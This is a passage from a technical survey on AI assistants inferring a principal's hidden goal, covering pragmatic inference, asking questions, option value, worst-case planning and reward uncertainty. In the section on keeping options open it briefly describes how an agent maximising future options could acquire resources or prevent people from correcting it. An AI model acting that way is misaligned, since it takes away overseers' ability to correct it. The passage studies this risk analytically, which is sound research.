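A game can have several fixed points, and the two players may not settle on the same one. For example, if a principal presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, it is consistent for each button to request the object of its own colour, but also for the colours to be swapped. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the most obvious convention, so an agent has to find that one.

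### The inference ceiling

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, identifies a limit on literal inference that remains no matter how rational the principal is. In its example, a principal and an agent take turns placing four blocks. The principal wants one of two shapes but does not care where it stands or which way it faces, so the agent learns nothing about the goal from the first block. The agent puts the second block on top of the first, as both shapes require, leaving each of them one block to place.

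The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

| Principal's block, then agent's | Reward if the goal is the low shape | Reward if the goal is the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
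| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the principal wants the low shape, to which the agent gives a prior probability b. The principal's only correct move is to place a block at the side. But someone who wanted the tall shape and was working alone could just as well start with the side as with the top. As β grows, the probability of a side block approaches 1 under the low shape and ½ under the tall shape. The literal agent's belief in the low shape therefore approaches

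b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

For a prior of 0.2, the probability of the low shape becomes 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. The agent does better with a side block only if this probability is above one half, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the principal places a block on top instead, the agent becomes certain that the goal is the tall shape and completes it with a side block. The principal gets the wrong structure either way, and the same happens for any prior below one third.

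A less rational principal would not help, because a lower β makes the side block weaker evidence. In general, suppose an action is one of k best actions under the true goal and one of m best actions under a single rival goal, where k ≤ m. Lazarski and Fisac prove that as β grows, the literal agent's belief in the true goal approaches mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is always below 1. When the two goals share the same best actions, the belief does not change.

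The ceiling applies to a single action. In a longer task, another action with the same likelihoods would double the odds of the low shape again, and the belief could pass one half. In the block game this cannot happen, because the agent's next move finishes the structure.

### Removing the ceiling

The literal agent goes wrong because it expects a principal who wants the tall shape to be indifferent between two moves, even though one of them could mislead the agent. The method that Lazarski and Fisac propose, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, corrects this with four levels of reasoning:

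- H0 is a principal who acts as if alone and is Boltzmann-rational.
- R1 is a literal agent. It interprets every action as H0's, then chooses its own action with some noise, governed by a separate coefficient βᴿ.
- H2 is a teaching principal, who values each action according to what R1 would probably do next.
- R3 is the agent that actually acts. It interprets every action as H2's and chooses the best response.

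The first three exist only in R3's calculations. In this example, the prior for the low shape is 0.2 and βᴿ = 1. After a side block, R1 gives the low shape a probability of one third, so it expects a reward of 2/3 from adding another side block and 4/3 from adding a top one. Because its choices are noisy, it still chooses the side 34% of the time. After a top block, R1 is certain of the tall shape and mistakenly chooses the top only 12% of the time. These probabilities give H2 the following expected rewards.

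| H2's goal | Side block | Top block |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore prefers the side for the low shape and the top for the tall shape. Both moves were equally good for H0 under the tall shape, but H2 prefers the top because a side block carries a greater risk that R1 will choose wrongly. When R3 sees a side block, its belief in the low shape approaches 1 as the principal's β grows. At β = 5 this belief is 0.71, which is enough for R3 to add a second side block and complete the low shape.

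This result depends on the noise in R1. With a prior of b = 0.2, an R1 that always took its best action would build the tall shape whatever the principal did, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either move. As βᴿ increases, H2's preference shrinks in proportion to exp(−κβᴿ), where κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b), or about 0.67 here. For R3 to approach certainty, the principal's β must grow faster than exp(κβᴿ). This requirement does not apply when the prior is one third or more.

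Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal policy pair in games they call action-separable. In such a game, no action is best for H2 under two different goals, so there must be at least as many actions as goals. After an action that identifies the goal, the two players must also still be able to earn as much as if the agent had known the goal from the start. The pair is then optimal because no pair can earn more than a fully informed one.

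The block game meets the zero-cost condition because two side blocks earn the full 2 points for the low shape, and a top block followed by a side block earns the full 2 for the tall shape. The earlier office supplies example does not meet it, because a principal with a slight preference gives up some value by making one of each item. Many ordinary signals also require giving something up, such as the time it takes to demonstrate something slowly.

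When the conditions hold, the method avoids the heavy computation of planning over beliefs. Its running time grows in proportion to the numbers of goals, principal's actions and agent's actions. It detects when a game is not action-separable, but it does not yet handle actions that rule out some goals and leave several possible.

Lazarski and Fisac call the resulting agent corrigible, meaning that the principal can steer it to any candidate goal whatever its initial belief. For validation, they run a small simulation of the block game with two goals and two moves, varying the prior and the rationality coefficients. No people took part, so the simulation does not test whether real users would choose the informative move.

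### When the principal is not teaching

A pragmatic agent can misread a principal who is not trying to teach. Milli and Dragan compare the two possible mismatches and prove that one is never better than the other, whatever the task. Write U(H, R) for the reward that a principal and an agent earn together:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(alone, literal) ≥ U(alone, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic agent is the best response to a teacher. The second requires only that teaching a literal agent is no worse than ignoring it. The third holds because the literal agent is the best response to a principal who acts as if alone. A designer who does not know whether the principal will teach therefore risks more by assuming a teacher.

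The table shows how large the difference can be in the block game. It gives the chance of building the right shape when the prior of 0.2 is accurate and each player chooses the best actions under its own model.

| Principal | Literal agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |

The literal agent always builds the tall shape, which is right four times out of five. The pragmatic agent always builds the right shape when the principal is teaching. But a principal who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching places a side block half the time, and the pragmatic agent then confidently builds the low shape. In this game, pragmatic inference is more accurate than literal inference only if more than half of principals teach.

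Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of agent on the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. As their theorem predicts, the pragmatic agent did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal agent did with people who were teaching. Even when people were teaching, the literal agent identified the reward function slightly more often than the pragmatic agent, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic agent did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

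Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. The pragmatic agent was still more accurate than the literal agent in this simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

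A model that predicts people's actions better may not fix this. Milli and Dragan construct a small dataset with two goals and three possible actions, and compare two likelihood models on it. The first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does. Yet after applying Bayes' rule, the first gives the full set of correct goals a probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. Inference depends on how the likelihood of an action differs between goals, and a model can predict actions well overall while getting those differences wrong.

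Evidence from Malik and colleagues is more favourable to pragmatic agents. They simulated a cooking task with four recipes, varying the principal's behaviour and the agent's assumptions separately, and found that the principal's behaviour mattered more. Averaged over the agents, the pair made the right dish 94% of the time with a rational teacher and 91% with a noisy teacher. When the principal acted as if alone, the rate fell to 70% for a rational principal and 41% for a noisy one. Pragmatic agents did about as well overall as a literal agent that assumed perfect rationality, and better than a literal agent that assumed noise. But with the noisy principal who acted as if alone, the literal agent with the correct model succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 36% and 41% for the two pragmatic agents.

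Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people, most of them with a technical background. Participants succeeded significantly more often with the pragmatic agent than with the literal one when there were five recipes, but there was no clear difference with two to four. The researchers had told participants which agent was designed to treat their actions as teaching, and an ordinary user might not know this.

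In reply to the objection, Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic inference makes the agent more responsive to the principal's actions, and so gives the principal more control over the outcome, even when the agent's model of the principal is inaccurate. The block game supports their claim about control, since a principal who wants the low shape can get it only from the pragmatic agent. But the principal has to know how the agent will interpret each move, and the reply doesn't solve the problem for people who don't. Their argument is stronger when users can learn how a pragmatic agent responds than when the agent meets a new person every time.

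### Principals who plan imperfectly

The Boltzmann-rational model accounts for mistakes in choosing an action but assumes the principal knows how much each action is worth. People also often make the mistake of faithfully carrying out a bad plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a principal who plans a few steps ahead, follows that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of planning varies at random, and the search for a plan is noisy.

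Sequential inverse plan search keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the observation. It periodically discards unlikely hypotheses and can propose new ones in their place. Because it assumes the principal makes plans along the way, it doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every goal in advance.

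In one test, a person in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. They use their only key on the first door, not realising they needed to collect two other keys, and can no longer reach the gem. The algorithm still infers that they wanted the blue gem, because someone who wanted it but didn't plan far enough ahead could make this move. In another test, a person goes the wrong way and turns back for a forgotten key. The Boltzmann-rational model gives substantial probability to people undoing their earlier actions, so it continues to favour the wrong gem after the person turns around.

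Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for every goal beforehand. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the observed path, and its average computing time per step.

| Domain (number of goals) | Inverse plan search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with the path known in advance | Seconds per step, first two methods |
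|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.55 and 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 and 154 |
| Words built from blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.15 and 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28.0 and 1,069 |

Inverse plan search clearly outperformed the standard method in the three larger domains, but largely because the standard method could not finish its calculations there. A version of the standard method that was given in advance the states the person would visit was more accurate than inverse plan search in all four domains, though it could not be used in practice. The advantage of inverse plan search is therefore mainly speed. The simulated principals also followed the planning model that the algorithm assumes. On paths produced by five real people, inverse plan search ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in one domain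 and 73% in another.

Inverse plan search also produced estimates that resembled human judgments. Eight people watched ten paths, including several that involved backtracking or failure, and estimated the goal at intervals. Their average estimates correlated more strongly with those of inverse plan search (0.89) than with those of the version of the Boltzmann-rational method that knew the path in advance (0.51).

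### Goals without a short list

All of these methods start from a few candidate goals, but people can want far more things than a designer could list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) study a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The observer knows only that it is an English word of three to eight letters, which leaves between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks.

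Their algorithm proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to filter the proposals. If someone puts "i" on top of "nk", the algorithm may propose "pink". If the person then stacks "t" on "p", "pink" still fits "ink" but has become unlikely, because someone who wanted to spell it would have no reason to cover the "p".

In an experiment with 100 people, the algorithm matched the distribution of human guesses somewhat better than exact inference over every possible word did. Its overlap with the human guesses was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference. It achieved similar accuracy while considering as few as two hypotheses at a time. Part of the resemblance came from shared errors, since both people and the algorithm held on to plausible words that early moves had wrongly suggested.

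Language can narrow the possible goals further. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) assumes that the principal has a plan for both players, follows their own part of it, and may describe some of it in an instruction. The agent uses a language model to estimate how probable the instruction would be under each plan. If a person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, their movements can show which one they need. The method gives some of the benefit of pragmatic inference without each player having to reason about the other's reasoning.

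In 30 maze problems, the agent gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both actions and instructions, compared with 0.55 with instructions alone and 0.31 with actions alone. Human raters averaged 0.67. In a household simulator, the agent averaged 0.63 with both, 0.37 with instructions alone and 0.25 with actions alone. The method checks every possible goal, so it would need changes to handle many more goals.

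Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out an error that any agent can make when acting alongside its principal. If the agent treats its own behaviour as part of the principal's plan, it will take its own inaction as evidence that the principal wants something that requires no help. The agent should account for how its actions have changed the situation, but it should treat only the principal's actions and words as evidence of the principal's choices.

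*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a larger role. As a person cooks, the model proposes possible dishes, scores how well each fits the person's actions and stated preferences, and revises the list. In cooking tasks, the system made fewer mistakes than methods that relied on actions or language alone. But these scores are not the probability that someone making a given dish would have acted this way, so the resulting beliefs do not have the same justification as beliefs computed from a prior and a likelihood model.

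An agent that helps while still learning the goal must also decide when its belief is strong enough to act on. *MindZero* (2026) describes this problem in a task where an agent helps someone bring together two coloured blocks. If the agent waits until the goal is obvious, little work is left. If it commits too early to the wrong goal, it can set the person back and then have to change course.

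## Choosing actions when several goals are possible

An agent with a belief about the goal still has to choose an action. If it thinks its principal probably wants tea, it could make tea, ask first, wait for a hint, or bring something acceptable either way. In a POMDP, the agent ranks these options by expected reward, and the ranking depends heavily on whether it can learn more about the goal before it has to commit.

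### When no more evidence can arrive

Suppose that the agent will never learn anything more about θ. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its best policy is then the one that is optimal for the average reward function:

R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ)

The proof is short. Fix a policy π, and let w_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s under π, with later visits discounted. These counts depend on the policy and the transition function but not on the rewards. The value of π under goal θ is the sum of w_π(s, a) R(s, a; θ) over all states and actions, so its expected value over the goals is

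Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{s,a} w_π(s, a) R(s, a; θ) = Σ_{s,a} w_π(s, a) R̄(s, a)

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with the known reward R̄. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest value under R̄ also has the highest expected value under uncertainty. The first step needs the "no more evidence" assumption because if the agent could observe something about θ, its actions, and therefore the counts, would differ from goal to goal.

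Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.6 that its principal wants tea and with probability 0.4 that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Tea has an average reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and coffee has −2, so an agent that maximizes average reward makes tea. An agent that was certain that tea is worth 2 and coffee −2 would do the same. Uncertainty about the goal therefore doesn't by itself make an agent cautious, and the agent will take a drastic, irreversible action if that action has the highest average reward.

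Averaging over the goals can still lead to a different action than acting on the most likely goal. If water were worth 3 whichever drink the principal preferred, the agent would bring water, even though it is not the best choice under either goal.

### The value of asking

Now suppose the agent can ask the principal which drink they want, at a penalty of 1. If the answer is always correct, the agent will bring the right drink, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 2 for making tea at once. At these odds, the agent would ask whenever the penalty is below 8.

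Whether the agent should ask depends on its belief. If the probability of tea is p, making the likelier drink is worth |20p − 10|. This is less than 9, the value of asking, as long as p is between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, the agent is sure enough to make the drink without asking.

Answers can be wrong, because people mishear questions and change their minds. If the answer is correct 80% of the time and the agent follows it, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5. The range of p in which a single question is worth asking shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.75. When p is above 0.8, the answer can't change the agent's choice, because tea would still be more likely even if the person said "coffee".

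If the agent may ask twice and errors are independent, whether it asks again depends on the first answer. The table leaves out the penalty for the first question, which the agent has already incurred.

| First answer | Probability of this answer | New belief in tea | Value of acting now | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.56 | 0.857 | 7.14 | 6.14 |
| Coffee | 0.44 | 0.273 | 4.55 | 5.00 |

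If the answer is "tea", the agent makes tea. A second question wouldn't help, because even a contradictory answer would return the belief to 0.6, and the agent would still make tea. If the answer is "coffee", the agent asks again, because a second answer could change which drink it makes. The plan is worth 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 5.00 − 1 = 5.2.

If the agent can ask any number of questions, the best plan is to keep asking until one drink is two answers ahead of the other. This plan has a value of about 5.88. The agent now asks again even after a first "tea", because the second answer, which still can't change its choice directly, can lead to a third question whose answer can.

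### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker

In all these cases the agent loses nothing by having the option to ask, and this is true in general. For a single decision, let b(θ | o) be the belief after observation o. Then

Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ | o) R(a; θ) ≥ maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) R(a; θ)

The agent chooses an action after seeing the observation on the left side, and without seeing it on the right. The left side cannot be smaller because the agent can ignore the observation and take the action it would have taken anyway. Since the new beliefs average out to the old one, doing so gives a value equal to the right side. The two sides are equal when a single action is best after every possible observation, as with the second question after "tea".

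The same reasoning applies to a whole policy. Ramachandran and Amir's proof relies on the fact that no policy gets more reward under a given reward function than the optimal policy for that function. An agent that learned the exact goal before starting would therefore do at least as well on average as one that had to use a single policy for every goal.

The guarantee holds only if making the observation uses up no reward, or less than the information is worth, and doesn't otherwise change the situation. The agent's likelihood model must also be right. Suppose the agent believes that answers are correct 80% of the time when they are in fact random. It will give up 1 unit of reward for an answer and follow it, for an expected reward of −1, when making tea would have given it 2. The guarantee also applies only to a single decision-maker, and it can fail for individual actions when two players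 hold different information.

An agent can get information from its principal by asking questions or by letting the principal approve or veto a plan. Hadfield-Menell shows that uncertainty about utility gives an agent an incentive to get such supervision.

### Keeping options open

Sometimes an agent can't ask which goal is right but expects to find out later. Its actions in the meantime matter because some of them could prevent it from achieving a goal that turns out to be the right one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the reward function immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

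*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* models planning under an uncertain objective as a delayed specification game. The principal reveals the whole reward function at a random time t, which the agent's actions don't affect. Until then, the agent learns nothing about the reward function. A taxi driver without a passenger and a restaurant before its first customer orders are in a similar position, and both can prepare for a range of likely requests.

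Once the agent knows the goal, it follows the optimal policy for that goal. Before then, it should choose the policy that maximises

E[ Σ_{i<t} γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

Here V̄(s) is the value of being in state s when the agent learns the goal, averaged over the goals the principal might reveal. The first part is the average reward from the basic result above. The second part is the option value, which is high in states from which the agent could still do well under many goals.

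If the agent has the same probability p of learning the goal at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The agent maximises the reward R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s), with the discount factor reduced to (1 − p)γ. It doesn't need to track its belief about the goal, because that belief stays the same until it learns the goal.

Suppose an agent looks after an empty room that it can permanently convert into a study or a workshop. It believes with probability 0.6 that the principal wants a study. The right kind of room is worth 1 per day, the wrong kind or an empty room is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the principal wants a study, having one is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total, so V̄(study) is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An empty room has a V̄ of 9, because the agent can convert it correctly as soon as it knows which kind the principal wants, and loses only one day's reward.

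| Chance of learning the goal each day | R′ for a study | R′ for an empty room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.90 | Build the study now |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.25 | Leave the room empty |

The two choices are equally good at p = 1/6, so the agent waits if it expects an answer within six days on average, and otherwise builds the study. If it were more than 90% sure that the principal wanted a study, it would build at once, however soon it expected the answer, because waiting a day reduces the total by a tenth. As p approaches zero, the option value disappears and only the average reward counts, so on this account an agent that doesn't expect to be corrected has no reason to stay correctable.

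Keeping options open isn't always harmless. If the prior is so vague that every state has the same average reward, the best policy before the agent learns its goal is to maximise its future ability to pursue whatever goal it receives. In the real world, that could mean acquiring resources. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* warns that an agent sharing an environment with people might also prevent them from correcting it, or move so far away that they can no longer do so easily. The paper's model rules this out by assuming that the agent cannot affect when it learns the goal.

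The paper's experiments use this model to score two agents that pursue a simple task in a grid world. One is an ordinary agent, and the other uses attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing, relative to doing nothing, how well it could pursue a set of random goals. The score assumes that both agents learn the true reward function at step 10 of 20.

In one world, the quickest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck. The penalised agent scored higher there on 78% of 1,000 random reward functions, and its average advantage across all 1,000 was 15.59. In the other world, a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. The penalised agent scored higher there on only 49%, with an average advantage of 1.22.

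The results were clearer when the true reward function penalised the side effect, with the penalised agent scoring 472 points higher in the first world and 495 in the second. When the true reward function was the exact opposite, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. These results suggest that the score measures something close to what people mean by avoiding side effects. The experiments didn't test an agent that plans with a belief over goals, because attainable utility preservation isn't derived from the delayed specification game.

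### Averaging over goals or sampling one

Averaging over goals can yield a higher expected reward than the shortcut of picking one goal at random, with probability equal to the agent's belief in it, and following the best plan for that goal. In the original drinks example, the shortcut means making tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4, compared with 2 for averaging. Sampling also rules out compromises such as bringing water, however good a second choice it is, because water is not the best plan for any goal.

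Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in the maze and household tasks from their 2024 work on ambiguous instructions. In one maze, a person asks the agent to unlock a red door, but there are two. The first gives access to both the blue gem and the green gem. The second is part of the most efficient plan for the blue gem, which is the more likely goal, but unlocking it makes the green gem unreachable. The averaging agent unlocks the first door, while the sampling agent unlocks the second 66% of the time.

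In another maze, the person asks for a yellow key, and three gems remain plausible goals. All three are on the left, so the averaging agent confidently fetches the key on the left without knowing which gem the person wants. In a third maze, the person refers to "this" door without making clear which one. The sampling agent chooses between the doors at random, which raises the chance that the person never reaches the green gem.

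Sampling did better than averaging in the one maze where the agent's belief was badly wrong. The averaging agent acted on that belief and did the wrong thing, while the sampling agent sometimes picked the right goal by luck. This result supports making the belief more accurate, or not relying on it completely, rather than choosing at random in general.

| | Averaging | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes: share of chosen actions that were optimal help | 97% | 91% |
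| Mazes: length of plan, relative to averaging | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Household: share of chosen actions that were optimal help | 87% | 59% |
| Household: length of plan, relative to averaging | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In these tests the agents stopped updating their beliefs once they started to help. When an averaging agent that used only the person's actions as evidence kept updating, its share of optimal choices in the mazes rose from 43% to 88%. Agents that also used the instruction had much less to gain, because they already had most of the information they needed.

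The averaging rule in these experiments values each action as if the agent will know the goal from the next step onwards, so it assigns no value to the information gained by asking a question. If the agent could wait without penalty, the rule would always rank waiting above asking, and the agent might wait forever. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has to plan over its possible future beliefs to decide when to ask.

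### Comparing stakes across goals

Rewards under different goals must be in the same units before they can be averaged. Suppose the principal's stakes are three times as high if they want coffee, so under that goal coffee is worth 30 and tea −30. Tea now has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and coffee has 6. The best immediate action switches from tea to coffee, although the agent still thinks the principal probably wants tea. This happens whenever the stakes for coffee are more than 1.5 times those for tea.

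Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying all the rewards by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Using a different factor for each goal can change it, and the agent may not be able to infer the right factors from the principal's behaviour. A perfectly rational coffee drinker would make the same choices, even between gambles, if every reward under the coffee goal were three times as large. A Boltzmann-rational one would make fewer mistakes, but the agent can use this to infer how large the rewards are only if it already knows the principal's rationality coefficient β.

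A common unit can help the agent compare how much is at stake under different goals. If the designer assumes that a minute of the principal's time is worth the same under every goal, the agent can learn the stakes from how many minutes the principal would spend to get the right drink. The comparison is only as reliable as that assumption.

Otherwise, designers can normalise the rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers only candidate reward functions that have the same mean and standard deviation under a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. If the reference policy serves tea and coffee equally often, the standard deviation of the reward is 10 under the tea goal and 30 under the coffee goal. Dividing each goal's rewards by its standard deviation makes the right drink worth 1 and the wrong one −1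 under both goals, so the agent goes back to making tea.

This method is sensitive to the reference policy. An outcome that the reference policy never produces adds nothing to the standard deviation, no matter how good or bad it is. A designer could instead scale every goal so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0, but then a single extreme outcome would shrink the differences between all the other outcomes under that goal.

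Any normalisation rule erases real differences in what is at stake. If the principal wants coffee because they are allergic to tea, the coffee goal should have more weight, but a normalised agent would treat serving tea to someone who wants coffee as no worse than the reverse. By normalising, the designer therefore judges how much each goal matters before the agent sees any evidence.

### Planning for bad cases

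Since maximising expected reward doesn't make an agent cautious about its goal, some researchers add caution separately. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The likelihood of a written reward r̃, if the true reward is r, is

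P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training environment when the agent optimises r̃)

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a grid test environment called Lavaland. The designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that sends the agent to a target while avoiding grass. The agent's actual environment also contains lava. Because there was no lava in training, a penalty or bonus for it would have made no difference there. The written reward function therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the agent remains very uncertain about how bad lava is.

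Uncertainty about the value of lava has no effect on an agent that maximises expected reward, because it acts on the average value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the agent's belief and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. This agent entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 noisy features of the terrain. All the methods performed poorly when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

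Worst-case planning has the drawback that adding a constant to every reward under one goal can change the agent's choice. With the original rewards, tea and coffee have the same worst case, −10. If the designer adds 5 to every reward under the coffee goal, the worst case for tea rises to −5 and the agent makes tea. If the designer subtracts 5 instead, the worst case for tea falls to −15 and the agent makes coffee. Neither change affects what a coffee drinker prefers, and neither would affect an agent that maximises expected reward.

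Rewards therefore need a common zero point as well as a common unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points: the value of the starting state, the value of the agent's typical behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward is available overall. Typical training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test environments. An advantage of using the starting state is that a very uncertain agent will tend to stay where it is.

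Pure worst-case planning also ignores probabilities. A goal with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 99% chance, as long as it is in the sample. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that focusing only on unlikely disasters can lead to absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method maximises a mixture:

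λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

Conditional value at risk is the average result over the worst few per cent of reward functions, such as the worst 5%. The designer sets λ between 0 (maximum caution) and 1 (no caution).

Suppose water gives a reward of 1 under either goal, while tea has an expected reward of 2 but averages −10 over the worst 5% of cases. The agent makes tea only if 2λ − 10(1 − λ) is greater than 1, which requires λ to be above about 0.92.

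Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory that can replace machine parts or let its machines age. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. With λ = 1, the agent never replaces any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaces them when a machine is in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the worst losses while lowering expected reward only slightly.

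Brown and colleagues also tried measuring each policy's reward relative to that of a human demonstrator. They used a small grid where the demonstrator had walked only on white squares. With absolute rewards, the most cautious agent took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also have negative rewards. With rewards measured relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red entirely. The baseline for measuring reward can therefore change which option counts as cautious. These policies were judged by the agent's own belief about the rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if that belief were wrong.

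*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to learning by trial and error and reports large gains over other methods when there are too few demonstrations to determine the reward.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are versions of one formula. They study language models trained on human preferences, where a separate reward model predicts how much people will like a response. Developers often train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For an uncertain reward r, the general formula is

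cautious reward = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

This is the expected reward after an adversary shifts probability towards bad outcomes, where τ sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for doing so. As τ grows, the result approaches the mean reward, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If r has a normal distribution, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

In the original example, tea has a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 96, but its rewards are far from normally distributed. The table shows what happens to the variance rule as caution increases.

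| τ | Exact cautious reward for tea | Mean minus variance/2τ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
| 1 | −9.1 | −46 |

The variance rule is accurate when caution is mild, but at τ = 1 it gives tea a value far below −10, the value of the worst possible outcome.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign, τ log E[exp(r/τ)], from a standard way of treating control as Bayesian inference. This formula gives a bonus for uncertainty. The same belief about the reward can therefore lead to bold or cautious actions, so the designer has to choose which formula to use.

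The cautious version helps only if the agent's uncertainty is high in the cases where its reward estimates are wrong. Reward models that share a blind spot will give similar wrong estimates, so the variance between them will be low. With only five models, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%.

Liu and colleagues avoid the need for a probability distribution over rewards. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the written one is r under the reference policy, and plan for the worst of them. With rewards normalised as described above, the agent maximises

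r J − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − J²)

where J is the policy's average written reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. If r is 1, the agent trusts the written reward completely. As r falls, the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour grows. If the true reward is in the set and the agent goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, this quantity is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalised departures from the reference policy without considering the whole set.

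This kind of caution makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things whether or not they are dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. In the drinks example, a perfectly answered question guarantees 9 whichever drink the principal wants, so even an agent that considers only the worst case would ask before settling for water.

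## Computing a policy: hardness, approximations and results at scale

A person can work out the best plan by hand when there are two drinks and a few possible questions. Longer tasks are much harder because the agent has to plan for every belief it might form. If the principal chooses among five actions at each step, the agent could see nearly 10 million different sequences of evidence in ten steps.

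### The difficulty of exact planning

Even when only the goal is hidden, planning can be as hard as in a general POMDP. Fern and colleagues prove this for the problem of deciding whether the agent has a policy that earns at least a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

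The result holds even if actions never have random effects. Removing that randomness makes a general POMDP easier, because the problem becomes NP-complete and a computer can at least check a proposed solution quickly. But removing it doesn't make a hidden-goal MDP easier, because the principal can still behave randomly.

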